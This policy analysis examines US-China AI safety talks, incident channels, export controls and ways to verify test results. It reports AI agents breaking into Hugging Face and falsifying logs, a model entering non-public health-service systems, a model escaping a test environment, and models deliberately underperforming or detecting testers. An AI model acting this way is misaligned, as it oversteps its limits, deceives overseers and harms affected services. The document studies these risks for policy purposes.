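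Trump and Xi could agree to more in writing in December. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AI is the summit's third main subject, but the American hosts have centred the agenda on innovation, energy and deregulation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Any guardrails are therefore more likely to come from a private meeting between the two presidents than from the summit's declaration.

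### What a working incident channel needs

China and the United States have had direct lines of communication before, with poor results. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told the paper that a notification system was easily achievable, but that the question was whether the two sides would use it effectively.

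Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. He says the two governments need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures, so that they can establish facts and intentions before either side overreacts. In his view, they can do this without trusting each other's strategic aims, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

Companies must first report incidents to their own governments, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Both countries have only part of such a system. Trump's task force demanded such reports in October, while China relies heavily on researchers to come forward.

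Next, the governments would have to agree on which incidents warrant a call. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer calls, making it easier for officials to take each one seriously, but it could also delay a call until after the harm has occurred.

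Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is useful because governments would need to send each other different messages in each case. The government of the country where an accident began would need to explain what happened, but if criminals carried out an attack, both governments may be victims and could help each other find the culprits.

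A competent person has to be available at any hour to answer a call. Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutes. They should be able to tell a serious incident from a minor one and reach the people who defend the affected systems. Sisson says a message about an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly go to the leaders of both countries.

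Finally, each side must be able to send a warning without giving away secrets. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but how long it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

The public texts provide none of this. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end.

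### Would it have worked for Hugging Face?

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Chinese developers publish their models' weights on Hugging Face, so Beijing had a legitimate interest in knowing whether the agents had touched Chinese companies' accounts or files.

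With a working channel, OpenAI would first have told the US government. The falsified logs would have made this harder, since the company could not rely on its own records of what the agents had done. Requiring a complete account before any report would have delayed the warning for days or weeks. It would be better to require a short early report that lists what is still unknown and can be corrected later.

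American officials would then have had to decide whether to alert Beijing. Triolo's test would have called for an alert, because agents had entered an internet service in one of the two countries without permission. It is doubtful that Chan's test would have, because public accounts describe an intrusion rather than serious physical or economic damage.

The same disagreement would arise over a June incident in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally with many other ways of contacting Washington. If the service had been Chinese, the notification threshold would have determined whether Beijing learned of the incident from the Americans or from its own security staff.

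The message could have been short, stating when the intrusion began, which services were affected, whether any agents were still active, and that a private company's test had gone wrong. The technical staff could have added signs to help Chinese companies check their own accounts, while withholding the flaws the agents had used until engineers had fixed them. Chinese specialists would have learned something about what OpenAI's agents could do even from those signs, which is a drawback of any useful warning.

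Beijing might not have believed this explanation. In November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how either government could assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. The explanation would be more credible if the call came before the Chinese had found the intrusion themselves, and if earlier warnings had proved accurate. Practising on minor incidents would therefore help, which is a good reason to start with a fairly low threshold.

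Bessent has said that the Hugging Face incident was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". That is a sensible principle for American law, but Chinese officials would still have wanted the US government to say what it was doing to stop the agents. The government can only answer that if the company cooperates.

### Copying, bans and spies

Twelve days before Bessent and He met in New York, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training their own models on American models' answers. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies called these efforts "malicious campaigns" and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China rejected the accusation as "groundless".

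The last part of the accusation was new. In April the White House science office had already complained of "industrial-scale campaigns", but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. The September statement came closer to doing so by alleging that Beijing knew about them, which is not the same as alleging that it ordered them. In the April memo, the office also argued on safety grounds that people who copy models this way deliberately remove the safeguards.

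Distillation makes an exchange on testing harder. American companies will be reluctant to explain how they test their safeguards to people they suspect of copying their models. Chinese companies have a similar problem with the incident channel, since a report they send to Beijing could reach the agencies that accused them. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, thinks the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings, once they trust each other more.

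Each side also limits the use of the other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. China blocks ChatGPT, and a foreign company would have to go through the official filing process to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. In January 2025 Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices, and several other states and federal agencies followed.

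Most of the American limits are company policies or rules for government staff. The United States has no general ban on Chinese models, and anyone there can still download the open-weight ones. Chinese testers are at a disadvantage because no Chinese institute can run its own copy of Claude or GPT.

Bessent's remarks show how little trust there is between the two countries. When he described the agreement on military AI in an interview, he also called Chinese models "dangerous", said attackers were using them, and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chen says Beijing sees this zero-sum attitude as the main problem in AI competition.

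The United States and China have agreed on at least one limit on military AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Export controls divide the two countries. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, citing national security, while Beijing says the restrictions are meant to hold back its development. The dispute carried into their first intergovernmental talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, where American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials objected to the American restrictions.

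China also has reason to be cautious. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that the United States should keep talking because that is how it gets "visibility into where China is going". She told an audience in San Francisco that refusing to talk would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (reported in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official reading her remarks could reasonably conclude that dialogue is a trap of the kind Sullivan described.

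### How much more could they agree?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. He says neither country wants to accept limits because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

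Chan is only a little more optimistic. He says Trump has more freedom to approve discussions because he believes America is ahead, but Chan considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Shenzhen remarks don't contradict McGuire or Chan, since neither Trump nor Bessent has described a commitment that would slow a company down.

Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would have the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The governments could base these talks on incidents that are already public, such as the Hugging Face incident, because they have less left to hide about them. Officials would have to explain when they would have called the other side and what they would have said, which would settle much of what the September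 texts left out.

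## Do export controls help or hinder cooperation on testing?

American export controls have made it harder to talk with China about AI safety, but they have not stopped the talks. They also help preserve an American lead that could allow time for longer tests at home. Nobody knows whether Washington could trade chips for Chinese commitments on testing, because it has never publicly tried. Testers in the two countries could probably share most of what is safe to share without an export licence, but the law is unclear enough to make a cautious institute hesitate.

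### Buying time with a lead

Anthropic's chief executive wants the United States to slow AI development while staying ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how badly a large group of agents could behave. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. Companies would keep training models but take longer to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

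Amodei's plan starts with evaluators embedded in each company, moves to limits that companies in democracies agree among themselves, and ends with coordination with authoritarian governments. Chip controls matter most for the second step. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He therefore wants that lead to be "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and wants Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. His company, Anthropic, had already argued in May for protecting the American advantage in computing. It would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its case needs checking.

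A longer lead does leave more time for testing. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, is four months ahead of the best Chinese model. Its developer can hold it back for 30 days of government testing and still be three months ahead. If the lead were one month, the same test would use all of it.

Waiting may set the United States back even less than that. Chinese developers learn from American models after release, through distillation and by copying proven methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not do this. Delaying an American release therefore delays them too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. This supports Amodei's case for domestic testing, but it also removes one reason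 to cooperate with Beijing.

The US lead over China helps testing only if someone uses the extra time to test. President Trump has treated the lead mainly as something to protect, warning that regulation would help China, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. The most the government has asked of companies so far is 30 days for testing. Amodei has since proposed principles for what Congress could require, including testing, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

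*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, criticises the plan using a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. The model has two racers and four variables: the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on the values, both racers pause, both race, both want to pause but each fears the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

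Amodei assumes the last case and relies on export controls to prevent the sprint. In the model, however, the racer behind stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, convincing test results might slow China more than chip controls would. But the model is simple, and a real developer without enough chips can't sprint very fast, however much it fears a catastrophe.

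An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that a close race is a reason for a truce, because neither power would upset the balance of power if both got transformative AI at about the same time. Events fit this argument a little better than the idea that a big lead makes agreement easier. The United States had a comfortable lead during the failed Geneva talks of 2024, and the gap had narrowed by September 2026, when the two sides agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. But models had also become much more dangerous in those two years, which probably did more than the narrower gap to bring the governments together.

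### Chips in return for tests

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, treat trade restrictions as a bargaining tool. They argue that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. The same approach could apply to testing. For example, BIS could license a Chinese company to rent more American chips on condition that the company let outside evaluators examine its models before release.

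Beijing wants relief from the controls. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told NDTV that China would like the United States to remove "containment measures", such as export controls, if it wants cooperation on AI. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said that almost nothing except perhaps Taiwan upsets Chinese leaders more than export controls.

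When Washington has relaxed the controls, though, it has asked for other things. In August 2025 it settled for 15% of the revenue from some sales, after Trump had first demanded 20%, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). When Trump approved H200 sales that December, he did not seem to have received anything from China in exchange (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Beijing has since held back many of the chips.

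This shows that Beijing won't concede much for a chip it can do without. There is no public sign that American negotiators asked for testing commitments, so chips might still work as leverage. Access to rented chips is probably worth more to Beijing, and is easier to withdraw. BIS could end a rental licence if the promised tests did not happen, but it can't easily recover chips already in China.

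According to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the possibility of trading away export controls also weakens allies' incentives to cooperate and encourages companies to keep their Chinese business ties in the hope of looser rules. The Dutch and Japanese governments, for example, would have less reason to restrict exports of their own chipmaking machines if they thought Washington might soon trade away its controls.

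China can also use export controls as leverage. In October 2025 it added five rare earth elements to its controls and announced rules for foreign producers that use Chinese materials, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce three weeks later. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep supplying critical minerals. The two governments have therefore already bargained over export controls, but the bargain concerned minerals rather than cooperation on testing.

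### Geneva and the suspicion of containment

The best evidence that export controls hinder cooperation comes from the Geneva talks. When Xi met Joe Biden near San Francisco in November 2023, he and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Six months later, Chinese officials in Geneva turned the talks to export controls, which Beijing saw as one more attempt to hold China back. On this reading, the controls kept the Americans from getting a proper hearing about runaway AI.

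But bringing up the controls may also have been a bargaining tactic. The same article describes a pattern of Chinese negotiators winning concessions by pleading that their country is behind, as Washington now thinks happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. Both explanations could be true, and the four participants' accounts aren't enough to distinguish between them.

New export controls have not always ended cooperation. China signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, about two weeks after BIS tightened its chip rules. A year later, with those rules still in force, Xi and Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. US-China talks on AI lapsed after that, but Sullivan blames the incoming Trump team's lack of interest.

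When Amodei proposed safety and containment together, Beijing's criticism focused on the containment. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook" for AI, the Associated Press reported. His critics were right that he wanted to slow China down, but he had also written that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

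Others in China were more open to talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. An account linked to Chinese state media said the United States must show that safety rules work on its own companies before substantive talks can happen. That condition is unrelated to chips, and a voluntary, unpublished American framework doesn't meet it.

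The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that in 2021 and 2022, American concern about the misuse of AI in general turned into a fear that China would reach very powerful AI first. That fear led Washington both to support American companies in the race and to restrict chips. If this history is right, lifting the controls would remove a grievance but would not end the race.

Trade disputes can also affect testing organisations. On 5 August 2026 China banned all dealings with Compliance Testing, an American company that it accused of helping the US telecoms regulator act against Chinese businesses. It also suspended some factory inspections by American certification bodies, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). Neither measure concerned tests of AI models. But the US Center belongs to the department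 that runs the chip controls, so Beijing could easily see the Center's testers as part of the same campaign against Chinese businesses.

### Three days before Shenzhen

Governments can also try to keep the two subjects separate. American negotiators did this in September 2026 by leaving chip controls off the agenda, and the two sides agreed on the AI dialogue. China took part just seven weeks after its August countermeasures, which included stricter controls on exports of drone parts to the United States.

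A harder test of cooperation came on 16 November, when BIS released its rule on remote access to chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion". The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

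Xi nonetheless gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and the Chinese summary of their meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Beijing could also have retaliated right away by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire. These minerals are used in chips and weapons. On 24 November it extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The previous suspension had lasted a year. The new date falls shortly after 10 January, the deadline for extending the trade truce, so China can still threaten to restore the ban and could do so soon.

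These events show that a summit can go ahead despite a major new control, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing accepts the separation. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Chinese officials blame divisions within the administration for the latest curbs and see good relations with Trump as their best hope of preventing more. If she is right, Xi kept talking because of the controls. That helps American negotiators but gives him little reason to offer anything on testing.

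The arrangement also depends heavily on the two presidents. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January. The AI dialogue would be a better test than a summit because specialists have to do the work there, but the November round may not have happened.

### Arms control under an embargo

The United States and the Soviet Union restricted trade while cooperating on nuclear safety for decades. From 1949 the Western allies coordinated their embargo on strategic technology through a committee called CoCom, which preceded the Wassenaar Arrangement. In the early 1960s, with the embargo in force, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical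 Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), this was possible because both countries gained from preventing an accident and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons.

The United States sometimes enforced export controls against the Soviet Union while cooperating with it on nuclear testing. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one the next month. That same August, President Reagan signed a law that punished Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, for selling the Soviet Union equipment that helped make its submarines quieter.

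Cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union suffered when their relations as a whole broke down. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter tightened controls on technology exports and asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II arms treaty. But the invasion prompted both decisions, so the export controls did not cause the treaty's delay.

The Cold War comparison is encouraging for simple safety measures but much less so for a limit on AI progress. The Soviet Union could build missiles without Western parts, so the embargo did not determine how many it had. Today's controls restrict the American chips that Chinese developers need to catch up. The United States and the Soviet Union also had roughly equal nuclear forces to freeze by the time of the first SALT agreements in 1972, whereas a freeze on AI today would leave China behind, as Goldstein and Salib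 argue.

Chinese experts may not like US-Soviet nuclear coordination as a precedent. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls mentioning it to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

### Does an exchange with China need a licence?

Export controls don't usually hinder cooperation that relies on public information. American export rules don't cover published information, so a Chinese institute can read the US Center's reports and use open-source test software without permission. Most unpublished technical information can also go to China without a licence if it isn't on the control list, the recipient isn't on a restricted list, and it won't be used for a prohibited purpose, such as weapons work.

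The main obstacle to sharing technical information can be who receives it. BIS put Zhipu (now Z.ai) on its trade blacklist in January 2025 and added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that also evaluates models, two months later. American testers need a licence to send listed organisations even fairly ordinary unpublished technology. The US Center could publish its assessment of GLM-5.2 freely, but it might need a licence to give Z.ai a private technical briefing on the same findings.

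A test's subject also affects whether it needs a licence. The control list covers some technology for hacking tools and dangerous pathogens, so a private test with a working attack or a laboratory protocol in its answer key could need one. But the hacking controls exclude information for reporting flaws or responding to cyber incidents when it goes to the people responsible for fixing the problem. A warning through the US-China incident channel would fit these exclusions well. Secrecy law would block sharing classified findings, such as those from the NSA's hacking tests, whatever the export rules allow.

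These questions also arise at a meeting in San Francisco, because telling a Chinese visitor there about controlled technology is a deemed export. Chris McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted new technology controls from the deemed export rule to protect American business. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied the rule to Anthropic's models. BIS could try to restrict a planned exchange in the same way, by sending a letter without advance notice. British and Canadian testers could also be affected, because passing controlled American technology on to China could count as a re-export.

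Uncertainty about what export controls allow can discourage lawful cooperation. After BIS blacklisted the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended, because they weren't sure what they could say. BIS issued a rule in 2020 to allow the necessary exchanges, and in 2022 extended it to other listed companies. It could do something similar for AI testing by publishing a list of the information that testers may share and the Chinese institutes that may receive it.

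Chinese testers face their own government's rules, including the registration requirement and the draft export controls of October. The National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026) describes a further draft that would let the commerce ministry penalise foreigners whose infringement of Chinese trade secrets threatens national security. A foreign tester who received unpublished details of a Chinese model would want written permission.

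### What testers can safely tell each other

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint safety work between rivals: it could advance AI everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They compare four areas of work and judge that cooperation would be easier on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and model evaluations. They base this on reasoning rather than an experiment, and they did not try to weigh the benefits.

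Protocols are fairly safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. An agreed definition of an AI incident, for instance, reveals nothing about anyone's model. Evaluations carry more risk because testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. The instruction to "think step by step" was once a new way to do this, and it also made models more useful. Sharing a new technique like that could directly improve a rival's models. A good private test of a dangerous skill could also show a developer how close it was to building a model with that skill.

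For a Chinese institute that is not on a restricted list, the legal and security risks of the likely exchanges look roughly like this:

| What American testers share | US export licence? | Risk of helping a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, software and scores | No | Low |
| Warning of an intrusion, with signs to look for | Probably not | Low, if flaws stay secret until fixed |
| Summary results for an unreleased model | Probably not, if unclassified | Moderate, because they show how far the model has got |
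| Unpublished code for safeguards | Depends on the code | Mixed |
| Private hacking or biology tests with answers | Quite possibly | High |
| Weights, or access without safeguards | Legally uncertain | High |

The exchanges most likely to need a licence are mostly ones a sensible tester would avoid anyway, so the controls hinder useful cooperation less than people debating them suggest. The main exceptions are work with blacklisted institutes and some exchanges about safeguards.

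Safeguards are hard to classify because the same information can help both sides or only one. A better filter against biological misuse would make Chinese models safer for everyone, much as the permissive action links made Soviet weapons safer. But a detailed description of the filter on an American model could help someone get past it. Testers could share the general method and what it failed to stop, while withholding the code and the successful jailbreaks. Some safety methods also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which improves both a model's behaviour and its performance.

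Several proposals for the US-China dialogue fall near the safe end of the table. MacCarthy would begin with information about risks and ways to assess them, without expecting an agreement. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the governments to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities. This would be harder because the governments would have to discuss how their companies develop models.

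Kimi K3's escape from a British-designed test in August would be a good first case for cooperation, because the weakness was in the test and the model's weights are already public. Telling Chinese testers how to fix the weakness would make their test environments safer without making anyone's models more capable.

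## How could one country check another's test results?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Fox News in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China kept any promise about AI, unlike in the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press.

Sacks was arguing against a slowdown in AI development, and he has a point, because nobody can yet rule out a hidden training run. But a test result is much easier to check. If a model's weights are public, the other country can repeat the test, as the US Center did when it ran its own copy of GLM-5.2. Checking is harder when the developer keeps the weights private, as American companies do with their best models and Chinese companies may soon.

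### What would have to be checked

Suppose a Chinese company reports that its new closed model scored 15% on a hacking test that both governments have agreed to use. American officials would want evidence that:

- the company ran the agreed test, with the agreed questions and settings;
- it tested the model that it actually offers to customers or uses itself;
- it reported the score it got, and not the lowest of several.

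A company could run the right test and report the right score but still mislead by testing a weaker version of the model.

One country's officials could open an account and test another country's model over the internet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists limits of this method. The officials wouldn't see models that a country uses only in secret, for instance for cyberattacks. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their prompts or internet addresses and give them different answers from those other users get. The answers also wouldn't show why the model behaves as it does, such as whether its safeguards were always weak or someone had removed them through further training.

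Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published a paper by 12 researchers from the United States, China and Britain. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) first turns broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, then discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers regard these approaches as complementary, but caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

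### Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers

Oversight relies on inspectors and the developer's own staff. The developer would declare which models it had tested, where it ran the tests and what the results were. Inspectors from the other country, or from a third party that both countries accept, would then visit. They would choose some tests to repeat, watch the staff run them, compare the new results with the original logs and interview engineers separately. If the accounts didn't match, they would ask for more access. Between visits, employees could report problems through a protected channel.

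Whistleblower programmes and interviews can uncover things that no instrument records, such as an instruction to run a test nine times and keep the lowest score. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, think both methods are likely to be effective. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they note that both have strong precedents and can help check many kinds of claim, including those about models, working practices and chip production.

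Oversight is the most mature of the three approaches because it needs little new technology, and physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. But American and Chinese inspectors have never examined each other's AI companies. An engineer in Beijing who told American inspectors about a hidden model could be charged with spying, and so could an American engineer who told Chinese inspectors about one. Any agreement would have to protect such people and convince them that they were protected.

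Inspectors also can't show that a company kept using the same model after they left, or that it has no other model at a site they never saw. Companies hold back information even from friendly governments. Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the full text of METR's report on its research, and Chinese inspectors could expect to get less information than that committee did.

### Cryptographic proof

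The other country can ask for a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, instead of trusting an inspector. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that prevents it from changing them later. It runs the model on the question and keeps every intermediate number. It then turns the calculation into equations and produces a file, the proof, showing that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The other country checks the file, usually in seconds. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", the file reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the claim is true.

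Most of the equations describe very long sums, because a neural network mainly multiplies and adds. A method called sumcheck makes these sums quick to check. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes *n* rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30. In each round, the checker sends a random number, the prover answers with a simple formula, and the number of terms left to check halves. A prover who starts from a false total is extremely unlikely to succeed, because it would need the checker to pick certain random numbers by chance.

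Producing the proof takes the most computation. The amount needed has fallen quickly across four recent systems, zkLLM (2024) and Sable, FlashProve and zkLLMPoT (all 2026), though they ran on different hardware and don't all prove the same thing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes both Sable and FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is the closest to a government test because it proves how well a committed model does on text that an auditor has chosen, though it covers only the main operations.

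| System | Size of model | Reported proving speed | Time per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 392 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | 255 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 23 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 tokens per second | 9 seconds |

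A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A test of 1,000 questions of that length would cost $64, which any government could afford, and keep one graphics chip busy for about 26 hours. Sable also takes its random choices from a seed the developer doesn't pick, so the developer can't rerun a question until it likes the answer.

The results of hacking tests would be harder to prove. The testing network's exercise on agents allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At Sable's rate, proving an attempt of that length would take about 16 hours and cost $39. In practice both figures would be higher, because the cost per token rises with length and Solberg measured nothing longer than 16,384 tokens. The proof would also cover only the model's side of the test, so testers would need other evidence that the simulated network the model attacked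 had behaved as agreed.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. Sable is therefore limited to open-weight models, where the other country could repeat the test anyway. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers the model's choice of only one token. It also doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use.

A more awkward problem is that both systems produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model rather than the original, because ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that vary slightly from run to run. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. That may be close enough for a test score, but a government that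 wants to know about the model in actual use would get proof about a near copy.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the original calculation, with a small allowance for rounding. In trials on five models, the method did not wrongly reject any of about 3.8 million honestly performed pieces of computation. However, its guarantee is weaker, because at the default setting a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Reducing the share a company could skip to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and a proof for a very small model of 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds.

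Even a perfect proof covers only the models that the developer committed to. It also can't show that anyone tried hard to bring out a model's abilities. If a model deliberately underperformed, the proof of its low score would still be valid.

### Cheaper checks that can be wrong

Checkers who can accept some uncertainty have faster options. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals only a few paths through it, so a checker can miss cheating elsewhere. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, and revealing one entry took a tiny fraction of that. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a calculation on the same model.

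Other methods check only the answers. With *DiFR* (2025), the checker runs a trusted copy of the model, scores how well each token from the developer matches what that copy would have produced, and combines the scores. The checker needs the weights or a secure place to keep them, so the method works best for open-weight models or inside a shared data centre.

An outsider can also compare a batch of answers from a service with a batch from the real model to judge whether they plausibly have the same source. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that this method detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using about ten answers per question. The method was the only identity check in that survey that a customer could run without the company's help. With a closed model, though, the customer has no original for comparison, so the method can show only that the service has changed since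 the last check.

False alarms matter as much as missed cheating. *CertClaim* (2026), which concerns commercial services, sets a maximum rate of false accusations that must hold for every configuration the company is allowed to use. Even a low rate could cause trouble between governments. If the rate were 1% and two countries ran 200 checks a year in total, they would wrongly accuse an honest developer about twice a year. They would do better to investigate further after a failed check than to treat it as proof of cheating.

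### Evidence from chips and data centres

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the infrastructure-based approach, in which governments can control where AI chips go or change how they work. This could help them find undeclared models, which neither a proof nor a visit to a known laboratory can do.

*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes a design that emerged from a meeting of about 40 researchers in Berkeley. The operator of a data centre declares what its chips have been doing. Devices attached to the existing equipment, such as taps on the network cables, record evidence of the traffic. A separate group of secure computers checks the declared work against that record, for instance by repeating a random sample of the work. These computers can send out only a small amount of data. The researchers chose equipment outside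 the chips so that neither country would have to trust the other's chips.

Engineers are now building small versions. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the British hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring, and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies would benefit if governments bought this technology, so the failures will be the most useful results.

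Amodo gives examples of claims to check, including that a group of chips is only answering questions, not training, and that the model on them has passed certain tests. A tester needs to check the second claim after the test is over. Scher and Thiergart suggest a stricter version, in which strong security keeps the weights inside one data centre and monitors watch that centre closely.

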